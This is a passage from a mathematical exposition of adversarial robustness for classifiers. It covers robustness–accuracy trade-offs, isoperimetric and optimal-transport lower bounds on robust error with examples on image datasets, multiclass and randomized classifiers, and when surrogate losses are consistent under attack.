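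The method that attains the rate divides the cube into cells, fits a polynomial to the labels in each cell, and assigns label 1 where the polynomial is at least 1/2. The cells must be at least about $\varepsilon^{1/(\beta+1)}$ wide to smooth away the crossings that are better removed. For $\beta = 1$ this width is $\sqrt\varepsilon$, the scale at which a robust classifier rounds a corner.

### The price of insisting on accuracy

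Zhang, Peng and Yang also ask what happens if the learner must keep its excess standard risk below a budget $b$ for every distribution in the class. For $\beta \le 1$ and $\alpha\beta < 1$, they find three ranges. With $\beta = 1$ and $\alpha = 1/2$, the cost of the attack is of order

$$\begin{cases}\varepsilon^{1/2} & \text{if } b\le\varepsilon^{3/2},\\ \varepsilon\,b^{-1/3} & \text{if } \varepsilon^{3/2}<b\le\varepsilon^{3/4},\\ \varepsilon^{3/4} & \text{if } b>\varepsilon^{3/4}.\end{cases}$$

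At $\varepsilon = 0.0001$, a learner with a budget of one in a million must keep almost every crossing, and the attack causes a loss of about 0.01. With a budget of one in a thousand, the learner can remove the harmful crossings, and the loss falls to about 0.001. A larger budget brings no further benefit.

A method that learns as accurately as possible from its sample therefore cannot always be as robust as possible, even if it can choose any decision set. This worst-case conflict grows slowly with the sample size $n$. In an example with one-dimensional inputs and an attack radius of $n^{-1/2}$, requiring the best possible standard rate multiplies the adversarial excess risk by a factor of order $n^{1/24}$. For a million samples, $n^{1/24}$ is about 1.8.

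Simulations show the same pattern. With 3,000 samples from a one-dimensional distribution with several crossings, the adversarial excess risk of the best classifier within the budget stayed almost constant for small budgets, fell for intermediate ones and levelled off for large ones. In another simulation, with 400 samples, Zhang, Peng and Yang chose the cell width by testing candidates either with or without an attack. As the radius grew, testing with an attack gave a clearly lower adversarial risk and raised the standard risk only modestly. Testing without one left many more inputs near a boundary.

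They also tested their method on 569 breast tumours, classified as benign or malignant from three measurements. Averaged over attack radii from 0 to 0.08, its error was 6.4%, compared with 6.8% for a neural network trained with projected gradient descent, 7.0% for TRADES and at least 8.9% for two nearest-neighbour methods. Its lead over the neural networks is small. The method suits data with few features. With 784 features and $\alpha = \beta = 1$, halving the learning error at the minimax rate would take $2^{393}$ times as much data.

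## How much robust error is unavoidable at a given radius?

For given data and a given attack radius, no decision set can have adversarial risk below a certain minimum. This minimum is at least the lowest standard risk. It is also at most the share of the rarer class, because a classifier that gives every input the more common label errs only on the rarer class and has no boundary to attack. Two kinds of argument raise the lower bound. Isoperimetry shows that dilation must enlarge a set of given mass by at least a certain amount, so even a small region of errors can endanger many inputs. Optimal transport pairs nearby inputs of opposite classes, and an adversary can always cause an error on at least one input in each pair.

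### How slowly an error set can grow

Among sets of a given volume, a ball grows least under Euclidean dilation. If we measure sets by the mass of normally distributed data instead, the slowest-growing shape is a half-space. Suppose that the $d$ coordinates of an input are independent and normal with standard deviation 1, and let $\gamma(E)$ be the probability that an input lies in $E$. The Gaussian isoperimetric inequality states that

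$$\gamma(E^{\varepsilon}) \ge \Phi\big(\Phi^{-1}(\gamma(E)) + \varepsilon\big),$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal number is below $t$. Half-spaces give equality, because dilation simply moves their flat edge by $\varepsilon$.

Let $E$ be the set of inputs that a classifier gets wrong, with mass 0.01. Since $\Phi^{-1}(0.01) = -2.33$, at least half of all inputs lie within distance 2.33 of $E$, and at least 99% lie within 4.65. These distances do not depend on the dimension $d$, but the typical length of an input is $\sqrt d$. For $d = 3072$ this length is about 55, so for at least half of all inputs, a change of about 4% of the typical length is enough to reach an error.

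A half-space of mass 0.01 begins at distance 2.33 from the centre. A typical input is 55 from the centre, but almost all of that distance is parallel to the half-space's boundary. Perpendicular to the boundary, the input is only about 1 from the centre, so the half-space is close. An error set of the same mass but any other shape is at least as easy to reach.

| Share of inputs misclassified | Radius at which half of all inputs can reach an error | As a share of typical length, $d = 784$ | $d = 3072$ | $d = 150{,}528$ |
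|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2.33 | 8.3% | 4.2% | 0.6% |
| 0.01% | 3.72 | 13.3% | 6.7% | 1.0% |
| 0.0001% | 4.75 | 17.0% | 8.6% | 1.2% |

The last column corresponds to colour photographs of 224 by 224 pixels. Mathematicians call this effect concentration of measure: in many high-dimensional spaces, every set that is not too small is close to almost every point. (Dilating the error set counts an attack as successful only if the classifier is wrong about the altered input's own label, which differs slightly from the definition of adversarial risk used so far.)

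### Two concentric spheres

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues tested this explanation in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples* (2018), using artificial data with a known answer. Each input lies on one of two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, with radii 1 and 1.3, and the classifier has to decide which. They trained a network with two hidden layers on 50 million points, and it made no errors on 20 million random test points. They then attacked it by moving inputs only along their own sphere, so the true label could not change. The attack found errors at an average distance of 0.18 from random starting points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

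Gilmer and colleagues prove that if a model misclassifies a share $\mu$ of the inner sphere, the average distance to the nearest error is at most of order $\Phi^{-1}(1-\mu)/\sqrt d$. In 500 dimensions, this expression is about 0.10 for an error rate of 1%. Doubling the distance would require an error rate of about 1.6 in a million. For a given error rate, the error set that stays farthest from the other points is a cap, the part of the sphere on one side of a plane. The networks that Gilmer and colleagues trained were about as robust as any model with the same error rates could be.

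The theorem doesn't make errors unavoidable. A simpler network, whose decision boundary is always an ellipsoid, learned to separate the spheres perfectly when trained on 50 million points. When trained on only one million, the network had 325 of the ellipsoid's 500 coefficients outside the range needed for perfect separation. Its estimated error rate was $10^{-20}$, but it still had adversarial examples.

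### Arguments that need no initial error

Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dilate the classifier's regions instead of its error set, so their result also covers classifiers that make no mistakes. Suppose that a classifier gives label $c$ to at most half of the unit sphere in $d$ dimensions. The other labels then cover at least half, and the sphere's own isoperimetric inequality shows that dilating their region covers everything except a share of at most

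$$\sqrt{\pi/8}\; e^{-(d-1)\varepsilon^2/2}.$$

Only inputs in this remainder can be safe. If the density of class $c$ never exceeds $V$ times the uniform density, then the safe fraction of the class is at most $V$ times the fraction of the sphere in the remainder. In 3,072 dimensions at radius 0.1, the remainder is about $1.3 \times 10^{-7}$ of the sphere. So even if $V$ is a million, at least 87% of the class is either misclassified or open to attack.

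A limit of a million is strict, because regions that look large in three dimensions cover tiny shares of a high-dimensional sphere. A cap that extends 60 degrees from its centre covers less than $10^{-190}$ of the sphere in 3,072 dimensions. If two classes evenly fill two such caps around opposite poles, a classifier that divides the sphere at the equator has no adversarial risk at any radius up to 0.52 (30 degrees along the surface). The theorem gives no guarantee in this case until the radius reaches about 0.54, because $V$ is so large.

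Images don't lie on a sphere, so Shafahi and colleagues prove a similar result for the cube of all inputs with coordinates between 0 and 1. If class $c$ has density at most $U$ and the classifier gives label $c$ to at most half of the cube, the vulnerable share of the class under $\ell_2$ attacks is at least

$$1 - U\,\frac{e^{-2\pi\varepsilon^2}}{2\pi\varepsilon}.$$

At the usual CIFAR-10 radius of 0.5, the guarantee is 93% for a class spread evenly over the whole cube. It vanishes if the density exceeds about 15 anywhere, and real images are far more concentrated than that. If each of the 3,072 pixel values in a class's images stayed within one half of its range, the density would be at least $2^{3072}$, or about $10^{925}$, somewhere.

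Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, a classifier can be fairly robust even when the data is spread uniformly over the unit cube. Suppose the label depends only on whether the first coordinate is above 1/2, so that each class fills half the cube. At radius 8/255, the classifier that follows this rule leaves only 6.3% of inputs vulnerable, in any dimension. Shafahi and colleagues note that their bound is weak for these attacks. They also describe a class of images whose robustness has no fundamental link to dimension, and conclude that the data distribution is the main cause of vulnerability.

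Another version of the argument, in *Adversarial Vulnerability for Any Classifier* (Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi, 2018), assumes that a generative model produces the images from random Gaussian vectors, so the Gaussian inequality applies to those vectors. If a class contains at most half of the vectors, at most 1% of all vectors both belong to it and lie farther than 2.33 from every other class. If the model stretches distances by a factor of at most $L$, moving a vector by 2.33 changes the image by at most $2.33L$. The strength of the conclusion therefore depends on how smooth the model is and how well it imitates real images.

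*The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning* (Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody, 2018) starts from a given error rate and covers a wide range of spaces with concentration of measure. In one of these spaces, inputs have independent coordinates and distance is the number of coordinates changed. With 784 coordinates and an error rate of 1%, a standard inequality shows that an adversary needs to change at most 43 coordinates on average to reach an error. The pixels of a photograph are far from independent, so this bound doesn't apply to images.

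### Are images concentrated enough?

One set of the right mass that grows slowly is enough to show that concentration does not make attacks on a dataset inevitable. Suppose that the average brightness of pictures is roughly normal, with a standard deviation of 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and that a classifier errs on the brightest 1%. An $\ell_\infty$ attack of radius 8/255 can raise average brightness by only 0.031, so only 2.2% of pictures are in this error set or can be moved into it. For an $\ell_2$ attack of radius 0.5 on pictures with 3,072 pixel values, the figure is 1.3%. The set grows slowly because pixels tend to be bright or dark together, so average brightness varies far more than it would if pixels were independent.

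Mahloujifar, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Empirically Measuring Concentration*, searched real image datasets for slow-growing sets of this kind. They found far too little concentration to explain the vulnerability of trained networks. Prescott, Zhang and Evans (2021), in *Improved Estimation of Concentration Under $\ell_p$-Norm Distance Metrics Using Half Spaces*, searched among half-spaces and found sets that grow even more slowly. Attacks on ordinary networks succeed on almost every image, so these networks' errors must lie near many more images than the data require.

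Later work supports this. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) studies classes that each have most of their mass in a region of tiny volume. This is also called concentration, but it has the opposite effect because it leaves room between the classes. In one example on a sphere in 100 dimensions, only one class is concentrated, and an attack of radius 0.1 can change the label of every input in that class. When both classes are concentrated, a classifier can be quite robust. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, says that high-dimensional geometry alone probably does not explain practical adversarial examples, since real data may lie near a structured surface instead of filling a sphere.

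### Pairing inputs of opposite classes

The transport bound extends the earlier two-point example, with half of the data at −1 and half at +1, to any data. If two inputs of opposite classes are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, an adversary that can move inputs by up to and including $\varepsilon$ can move either one to their midpoint. Any label there is wrong for one of the two inputs, so at least one of them is vulnerable, whatever the decision set.

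Now suppose that the classes are equally common, and pair off as much of class 0 with class 1 as possible, using only pairs at most $2\varepsilon$ apart. Let $D_\varepsilon$ be the smallest share of each class that must remain unpaired. At least half of the paired inputs are vulnerable, so every classifier has an adversarial risk of at least $\tfrac12(1-D_\varepsilon)$. Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal (2019), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness from Optimal Transport*, and Pydi and Jog independently proved that this bound is exact:

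$$\min_A R_\varepsilon(A) = \tfrac12\,(1 - D_\varepsilon).$$

In optimal transport terms, $D_\varepsilon$ is the smallest amount of mass that must move farther than $2\varepsilon$ to carry one class onto the other. At radius zero, the formula gives the lowest standard risk. When $D_\varepsilon$ reaches zero, no classifier does better than guessing.

For the two bell curves with means −1 and +1, a radius of 0.5 allows pairs up to 1 apart. Shifting class 0 right by 1 centres it at 0, where 61.7% of its mass overlaps with class 1. We can therefore pair this share of class 0 with class-1 inputs exactly 1 away, so any classifier has an adversarial risk of at least half of 0.617, or 0.309. The threshold at zero has exactly this risk, so the threshold and the pairing are both optimal. At radius 1 or more, class 0 can be shifted by 2, which moves it exactly onto class 1, so all inputs can be paired.

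Bhagoji and colleagues solve the same problem for bell-shaped classes in any number of dimensions. Suppose that the coordinates are independent with standard deviation 1, and that coordinate $i$ has mean $+\mu_i$ in one class and $-\mu_i$ in the other. An $\ell_\infty$ attack reduces each $|\mu_i|$ by $\varepsilon$, or to zero if it is smaller than $\varepsilon$. The least adversarial risk is

$$\Phi\Big(-\sqrt{\textstyle\sum_i \max(|\mu_i|-\varepsilon,\,0)^2}\Big),$$

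and a linear classifier attains it. For the weak features in the example of Tsipras and colleagues, the formula shows that no classifier restricted to them can beat the averaging rule's 93% accuracy at radius 0.015, and that from radius 0.03 on none does better than guessing. When the features differ in strength, the attack erases the weak ones first, so the best classifier changes with the radius.

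For classes of unequal size, Bungert and colleagues give a version of the formula that transports the data onto a copy with swapped labels. Equivalently, the least adversarial risk is the greatest mass of class 0 that we can pair with an equal mass of class 1. In Frank's example where class 0 makes up 10% of the data and lies in the middle of class 1, every class-0 input has a partner within reach at radius 0.15, which is why the minimum risk is 10%.

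### The matching problem for a sample

For a finite sample, the least possible number of errors is the size of the largest matching in a graph. The graph has an edge between two inputs of opposite classes if they are at most $2\varepsilon$ apart, and a matching is a set of edges in which no input appears twice.

Suppose that class-0 inputs lie at 0, 2 and 6 on a line, class-1 inputs lie at 1, 3 and 9, and the radius is 0.6. Three pairs are close enough to conflict: 0 with 1, 2 with 1, and 2 with 3. The largest matching contains two of them, 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, so every classifier makes at least two errors under attack. Two errors are enough, because removing the inputs at 1 and 2 leaves no conflicts, and a classifier can then correctly label the whole ball around each of the other four inputs. The least adversarial risk is therefore 2/6, which agrees with the formula because one in three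 inputs of each class remains unpaired.

König's theorem guarantees that, in every such graph, the smallest set of inputs whose removal ends all conflicts is the same size as the largest matching. A standard matching computation can therefore replace a search over infinitely many decision sets.

### Bounds on image datasets

Bhagoji and colleagues applied this method to three collections of small images: MNIST (handwritten digits), Fashion-MNIST (clothing) and CIFAR-10. They took 2,000 training images from each of classes 3 and 7 in every collection. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the bound for MNIST was zero at almost every radius below 0.5. It jumped to 50% at 0.5, because an attack of that size can change either of any two images into their average. For CIFAR-10, the bound became positive only above a radius of 0.2, or 51/255.

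Pydi and Jog obtained a similar result for cats and dogs in CIFAR-10 (classes 3 and 5). The bound was zero up to an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 40/255, five times the usual test radius of 8/255. The most robust CIFAR-10 model in Bunzel's comparison misclassifies 24.7% of images attacked at 8/255, although it distinguishes ten classes rather than two. In these samples, none of that error is due to overlap between cats and dogs.

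Under $\ell_2$ attacks, Bhagoji and colleagues found that the gap between the bound and the error of adversarially trained networks widened as the radius grew and was especially large for CIFAR-10. Adversarial training stopped converging beyond a radius of 3.8 for MNIST, 4.8 for Fashion-MNIST and 1.5 for CIFAR-10. It failed at the smallest radius on CIFAR-10 even though its classes left the most room for a robust boundary, since making them indistinguishable took a much larger radius than for the other two datasets.

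A bound of zero on a sample is weak evidence about new images, however, because the classifier that attains it may only memorize a ball around each image. The bound for a sample is also, on average, too low for the underlying distribution, because the best decision set for a sample can fit accidental gaps between the sampled points. This bias can be extreme in high dimensions. Suppose that two equally likely classes follow the same normal distribution in 3,072 dimensions, with standard deviation 1 in each coordinate. The input then carries no information about the label, so no classifier can have a risk below 50%, even without an attack. But in a sample of 5,000 inputs per class, even the closest pair will almost certainly be more than 70 apart, so the computed bound is zero up to a radius of 35.

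Pydi and Jog addressed this by replacing each image with a Gaussian cloud of noisy copies. For CIFAR-10 at an $\ell_2$ radius of 3, the bound rose from zero to 25%. This bound applies to the noisy copies, and the noise had a standard deviation of half the average distance between images of the two classes. Two such clouds at the average distance overlap so much that the best classifier errs on 16% of inputs before any attack, so we can infer little from the 25% bound about robust error on clean photographs.

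In *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, García Trillos and García Trillos (2025) extend the method to other measures of error, including cross-entropy, the smooth loss that most networks minimize in training. The bound for the 0-1 loss is also valid for cross-entropy, but a direct calculation gives a higher one. They tested this calculation on 200 MNIST digits from four classes. Under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, the bound rose in steps as the radius grew, because the distances between digits cluster around certain values. With so few images, this bound has the same weakness as the earlier sample bounds.

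### Why the two bounds differ

The bound from an error set applies to one classifier with a known error rate, while the transport bound applies to the best classifier for the data. The two bounds can differ widely, as the concentric spheres show. The spheres are 0.3 apart, so below a radius of 0.15 no inputs of opposite classes can be paired. The transport bound is therefore zero, and a boundary halfway between the spheres achieves zero robust error. Yet for any classifier that errs on 1% of the inner sphere, an attack of radius 0.1 can reach an error from almost half of that sphere. The bounds are consistent because the halfway boundary makes no errors on either sphere, so the error-set bound doesn't restrict it.

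The reverse can also happen, as in the two-point example. The threshold at zero makes no errors there, so dilating its error set gives a bound of zero at any radius, but the transport bound is 50% once the radius exceeds 1. Bhagoji and colleagues list as an advantage of their method that it can give a positive bound even when a perfect classifier exists. They add that it works at every radius, while bounds based on concentration are uninformative until the radius passes a threshold that depends on the space.

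Shafahi and colleagues' theorem connects the two approaches, since it needs no initial error but assumes that each class is widely spread. If two equally common classes on the sphere are spread this widely, every classifier has an adversarial risk close to 50%, and the transport formula implies that almost all of one class can be paired with nearby points of the other. For instance, in 3,072 dimensions, if neither density exceeds a million times the uniform one, at least 87% of each class has a partner within a distance of 0.2. *Classifier-independent Lower-Bounds for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) also combines the two approaches, using the high-dimensional geometry of each class to make transport bounds explicit.

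## Does the picture hold for several classes and for graded outputs?

A classifier with more than two labels divides the input space into several regions, and a classifier with graded outputs gives each input a score instead of a label. In both cases the adversarial risk still splits exactly into the ordinary risk and a boundary term, but many of the two-class proofs no longer work.

### From a decision set to a partition

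Suppose there are $K$ classes with densities $\rho_1, \dots, \rho_K$, and the classifier gives label $i$ to the region $A_i$. For a class-$i$ input, every other region is wrong, so the adversary succeeds if any point outside $A_i$ is within reach. The attack therefore dilates the union of the wrong regions, and the adversarial risk is

$$R_\varepsilon(A_1,\dots,A_K) = \sum_{i=1}^K \rho_i\big((A_i^c)^\varepsilon\big).$$

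Subtracting the standard risk from the adversarial risk leaves one strip for each class, just inside the edge of that class's region. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023), in *On the existence of solutions to adversarial training in multiclass classification*, write the sum of these strips as a nonlocal total variation with one term per class. With two classes, the strips are the inner and outer strips of the nonlocal perimeter.

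At small radius, a smooth piece of boundary between $A_1$ and $A_2$ has weight $\rho_1+\rho_2$. Class-3 inputs near it don't count, because the classifier already mislabels them. The weight of a boundary therefore depends on which two labels it separates. Where three regions meet, the three boundaries may have different weights, which would affect the angles between them. If all three classes are equally dense there and attacks are Euclidean, the shortest boundaries in the plane meet at angles of 120 degrees, as soap films do. This is a heuristic, because the selection theorem for small radii covers only two classes.

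### Three inputs that conflict in pairs

When the attack radius is positive, three-way conflicts can make it worthwhile to answer at random. In one example, three equally likely inputs, one from each of three classes, lie at the corners of an equilateral triangle with side 1.9, and the attack radius is 1. The balls around any two inputs overlap, but no point lies in all three, because the centre of the triangle is 1.10 from each corner.

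A partition can protect only one of these inputs, since protecting two would require two labels where their balls overlap. Its adversarial risk is therefore at least 2/3. A randomized classifier can reduce the risk to 1/2. In each overlap, it chooses between the two inputs' labels with equal probability, and in the rest of each ball it gives that input's label. It is then right at least half the time. This works only if the adversary must choose the altered input before the classifier draws its label.

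This example appears independently in *The Multimarginal Optimal Transport Formulation of Adversarial Multiclass Classification* (García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim, 2022) and *Characterizing the Optimal 0-1 Loss for Multi-class Classification* (Dai, Ding and colleagues, 2023). With two classes, randomizing never lowers the minimum risk, because cutting an optimal score at almost any height gives an equally good set. Cutting fails in this example because two classes each have score 1/2 in an overlap, so a cut below 1/2 assigns the overlap to both classes and a cut above 1/2 assigns it to neither.

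Other two-class arguments fail for similar reasons. The union and intersection of two decision sets are again decision sets, which is how we obtained a largest and a smallest minimizer. But if we take the union of two partitions class by class, the new regions can overlap, and if we take the intersection, they can leave gaps. The repair that made a minimizer valid at every point also fails, because applying it to each class separately can produce scores that add up to more than 1.

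The triangle example cannot occur under $\ell_\infty$ attacks, because cubes with parallel sides that overlap in pairs always share a common point. But a ring of inputs can have the same effect. One example has five equally likely inputs at (0,0), (2,0), (3,2), (1,3) and (−1,2), with labels 1, 2, 1, 2 and 3, and an $\ell_\infty$ radius of 1.1. Each input conflicts only with its two neighbours in the ring. A partition can protect at most two of the five inputs, so its risk is at least 60%, while a randomized classifier achieves 50%.

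### Transport among several distributions

The two-class transport formula pairs inputs of opposite classes. García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim extend it to groups. After an attack, the learner's best answer at any point is the class with the most mass there. The best possible accuracy is therefore the total of these largest masses, and the adversary tries to make this total small by moving different classes onto the same points. In symbols, with $\mu_i$ for the distribution of class $i$ (including its share of the data), the least adversarial risk is

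$$1 - \min\big\{\lambda(\mathcal X) : \lambda \ge \tilde\mu_i \text{ for every } i\big\}.$$

Here $\tilde\mu_i$ is class $i$ after an attack that moves each input by at most $\varepsilon$, and $\lambda$ is a distribution of mass large enough to cover every attacked class. Its total mass is $\lambda(\mathcal X)$.

Equivalently, the adversary sorts the data into groups. A group contains at most one input from each class, and all its members must be able to reach a common point. The adversary may divide an input's mass among several groups, but all members of a group contribute equal mass. Each group adds this mass to the total only once, because the learner can be right about only one member. This is a multimarginal optimal transport problem, which matches several distributions at once instead of two.

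In the triangle, the adversary moves half of each input's mass towards each of the other two. This gives three pairs, with mass 1/6 from each input in a pair, so the best accuracy is 1/2. If the side of the triangle is at most 1.73, the three balls share a point, and the adversary can form a single group with mass 1/3 from each input. The minimum risk then rises to 2/3, and randomizing no longer helps. The common point makes no difference if one class has at least half of the data. For example, if the three inputs have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, always answering with the most common class is optimal in both triangles, with a risk of 0.4.

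Forming the largest groups isn't always the best attack. Suppose three equally likely inputs of different classes share a common point, and each also conflicts with a partner of its own. Grouping the three leaves their partners unmatched and causes errors on 2 of the 6 inputs, while forming three pairs causes errors on 3.

### Existence of a best classifier

García Trillos, Jacobs and Kim (2023) prove that an optimal probabilistic classifier exists for any number of classes when the adversary may move inputs a distance of at most $\varepsilon$. This limit corresponds to a transport cost that is zero up to $\varepsilon$ and infinite beyond it, which they approximate by an increasing sequence of continuous costs. For each continuous cost, the dual of the transport problem gives an optimal classifier, and they show that a limit of these classifiers solves the original problem. The proof requires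 every bounded sequence in the space to have a convergent subsequence, as in Euclidean space.

For all but countably many radii, the same classifier is also optimal when the adversary must stay strictly within $\varepsilon$. With two classes, the earlier theorem of Bungert and colleagues covers every radius in this open-ball case. The new theorem improves the two-class result for closed balls because its minimizer is a Borel set, whereas earlier proofs needed the larger family of universally measurable sets. For three or more classes, the theorem does not provide a best partition.

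### Lower bounds on image datasets

For a finite sample, Dai and colleagues turn the problem into a linear program. Let $p_v$ be the probability of input $v$, and let $q_v$ be the probability that the classifier labels it correctly under the worst attack. The program maximizes $\sum_v p_v q_v$, subject to the $q_v$ in any group of inputs with a common reachable point summing to at most 1. The solution gives the exact minimum risk and a classifier that attains it. Finding the best partition requires every $q_v$ to be 0 or 1, which makes the problem NP-hard.

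Even the linear program can be too large, because the number of possible groups grows very quickly with the number of classes. Both Dai and colleagues and García Trillos, Jacobs and colleagues (2024), in *An Optimal Transport Approach for Computing Adversarial Training Lower Bounds*, therefore ignore groups with more than $L$ members. This removes options from the adversary, so the result is still a valid lower bound. The 2024 paper proves that the bound falls by at most

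$$\sum_{k>L}\Big(\frac kL-1\Big)m_k,$$

where $m_k$ is the mass of the groups of size $k$ in an optimal attack. In the triangle with a common point, that attack is one group of three with mass 1/3. For $L=2$ the formula gives 1/6, which is exactly the difference between the true risk of 2/3 and the bound of 1/2 from pairs alone.

On image data under $\ell_2$ attacks, larger groups mattered little at moderate radii. Dai and colleagues found about 3 million groups of three and 10 million groups of four in the CIFAR-10 training set at radius 3, but including them did not change the bound. At small radii, an upper bound on the risk of the best partition was also close to the lower bound, so randomizing can help little there.

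The $\ell_\infty$ norm behaves differently at large radii because a grey image with every pixel at 1/2 is within 0.5 of every image. An attack of radius 0.5 can therefore turn an image of any class into this grey one. With ten equally common classes, the minimum risk is then 90%, while the bound from pairs is 50%.

Trained networks are far from these bounds. In one test, Dai and colleagues used 1,000 CIFAR-10 images each of planes, birds and ships. At a radius where the minimum risk was near zero, a network trained with TRADES had an error of about 60%, not much better than the 67% of random guessing. They also compared their ten-class bounds with the best certified models they found, whose robustness is proven.

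| Dataset | $\ell_2$ radius | Error of the best certified model | Lower bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 1.52 | 27% | 0 |
| MNIST | 2.0 | 44% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 1.0 | 60% | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 2.0 | 80% | 0 |

These figures date from 2023, and the bounds say as little about new images as the two-class bounds for samples did.

### Scores instead of labels

A two-class classifier can give each input a score $u$ between 0 and 1 instead of a label of 0 or 1. With the absolute-value loss $|u-y|$, the adversarial risk equals the ordinary risk plus $\varepsilon$ times the nonlocal total variation, as in the two-class existence proof. The perimeter identity therefore still holds, with total variation in place of perimeter.

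For any other loss, we can still subtract the ordinary risk from the adversarial risk, and the split remains exact. Bungert and colleagues point out, however, that the extra term is then harder to interpret. Cutting the score at every height makes it clearer. Let $\ell_0(u)$ and $\ell_1(u)$ be the losses for the two classes, with $\ell_0$ rising from 0 and $\ell_1$ falling to 0, and let $A_t$ be the set where $u\ge t$. The adversarial risk of the score is

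$$\int_0^1 \Big[\ell_0'(t)\,\rho_0(A_t^{\varepsilon}) + |\ell_1'(t)|\,\rho_1\big((A_t^c)^{\varepsilon}\big)\Big]\,dt.$$

Each height contributes an adversarial risk in which the two kinds of error have different weights:

| Loss | Weight of class-0 errors at height $t$ | Weight of class-1 errors |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute value | $1$ | $1$ |
| Squared | $2t$ | $2(1-t)$ |
| Cross-entropy | $1/(1-t)$ | $1/t$ |

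Only the absolute-value loss gives the same problem at every height, which is why its extra term is a single total variation. At height $t$, the squared and cross-entropy losses both weight wrongly including a class-0 input against wrongly excluding a class-1 input in the ratio $t$ to $1-t$. At height 0.9, the first error counts nine times as much as the second, so the set shrinks to places where label 1 is very likely even under attack.

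The split becomes an approximation only if we replace the extra term with a simpler penalty, such as one on the gradient of the score. For a smooth score and a small radius, the extra term is approximately

$$\varepsilon\int \|\nabla u\|_*\,\big(\ell_0'(u)\rho_0+|\ell_1'(u)|\rho_1\big)\,dx.$$

In regression, where the target $y$ can be any real number, the split is again exact, but the extra term no longer has an obvious interpretation as a perimeter. The term also depends on the loss. For example, if a linear model predicts $w\cdot x$ with error $r$, an attack can increase $|r|$ by $\varepsilon\|w\|_*$. The absolute-value loss then increases by this same amount for every input. The squared loss increases by $2\varepsilon\|w\|_*|r|+\varepsilon^2\|w\|_*^2$, which is larger for inputs that the model already predicts badly.

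### General losses for several classes

In October 2025, García Trillos and García Trillos extended the transport formulation to convex losses and any number of classes. For a finite sample, the search over all probabilistic classifiers becomes a convex problem with finitely many unknowns. If the loss depends only on the probability given to the true class, the adversary again moves the classes towards a common distribution $\lambda$, but a penalty replaces the requirement that $\lambda$ cover every attacked class. For cross-entropy, this penalty is related to the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions.

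For cross-entropy, the solution assigns a number $\phi_i(x)$ to each class-$i$ input $x$. At any point $z$, the best classifier gives class $i$ a probability proportional to $e^{m_i(z)}$, where $m_i(z)$ is the largest $\phi_i(x)$ among the class-$i$ inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $z$. A class with no inputs within $\varepsilon$ of $z$ gets probability zero. This is the softmax formula that most networks use in their last layer.

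The result depends on the loss function. If three inputs from different classes have probabilities 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 and share a reachable point, the best classifier under the 0-1 loss always predicts the most common class and has a risk of 0.4. Under cross-entropy, the best classifier assigns the classes those same probabilities, and its loss is 0.95, more than twice the 0-1 bound.

### When a surrogate loss gives a robust classifier

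Gradient descent can't minimize the 0-1 loss, because a small change in the score usually doesn't change the label or the loss. Training therefore uses a surrogate, a loss that changes gradually with the score. With two classes, the sign of the score $f(x)$ decides the label, and a common surrogate is the logistic loss $\phi(\alpha)=\log(1+e^{-\alpha})$, where $\alpha$ is $f(x)$ if the true class is 1 and $-f(x)$ if it is 0. A surrogate is consistent if, for any sequence of score functions, the 0-1 risk approaches its minimum whenever the surrogate risk approaches its own.

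The usual convex surrogates are consistent without an adversary, but they can fail to be consistent under attack. For the two bell curves with means −1 and +1, an adversary with an attack radius of 1.5 can make the classes indistinguishable, so the lowest logistic risk is $\log 2$, which the score 0 attains. A score that is a tiny positive number to the right of zero and a tiny negative number to the left has a worst-case logistic loss of almost $\log 2$, so its surrogate risk is nearly optimal. But its labels still change at zero, so its adversarial risk is 69%, whereas giving every input the same label achieves 50%.

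Where the classes tie, a convex surrogate pushes the score towards zero and hardly penalizes either sign. Without an attack the sign there doesn't matter, but under attack a wrong sign at one point endangers every input within reach of it. Frank and Niles-Weed proved that a surrogate is consistent under attack for every two-class distribution exactly when

$$\min_\alpha \tfrac12\big(\phi(\alpha)+\phi(-\alpha)\big) < \phi(0).$$

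No convex loss satisfies this condition, because its average at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ is never below its value at 0. Awasthi and colleagues found that convex surrogates also fail for restricted families such as linear models. The ramp loss does satisfy the condition. It equals 1 for negative $\alpha$, then falls linearly to 0 and stays there, so its average at $\alpha$ and $-\alpha$ can be as low as 1/2, while its value at 0 is 1. In the bell-curve example, it gives the tiny scores a risk close to 1 and a large constant score a risk of 1/2. But the ramp loss is not convex, and its gradient is zero on the flat parts, so gradient descent has no direction to follow there.

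A convex surrogate can still be consistent for particular data distributions. Frank proved that, under reasonable assumptions on the distribution, this happens exactly when the adversarial minimizer is unique up to degeneracy. The integral over heights suggests why. A nearly optimal surrogate risk means that the sets at most heights are nearly optimal for their own weights, but it doesn't guarantee this at any single height, including the one where we cut the score to obtain labels. If the minimizer is unique, the sets just above and just below the cut nearly determine the set between them. With several minimizers, the set at the cut can mix them and do worse than any of them.

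For the two bell curves, the logistic loss is therefore consistent at radii below 1 and can fail at radius 1 and above. In the example where the probability of label 1 jumps from 1/4 to 3/4 at zero, the minimizer is not unique at any radius, so the logistic loss is not guaranteed to be consistent.

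## When does a ball of fixed radius misdescribe an attack?

The adversarial risk assumes that an adversary can reach every point within $\varepsilon$ of an input and that the input's original label is correct at all of them. Other definitions drop one or both assumptions and can rank the same classifiers differently.

### What counts as a successful attack

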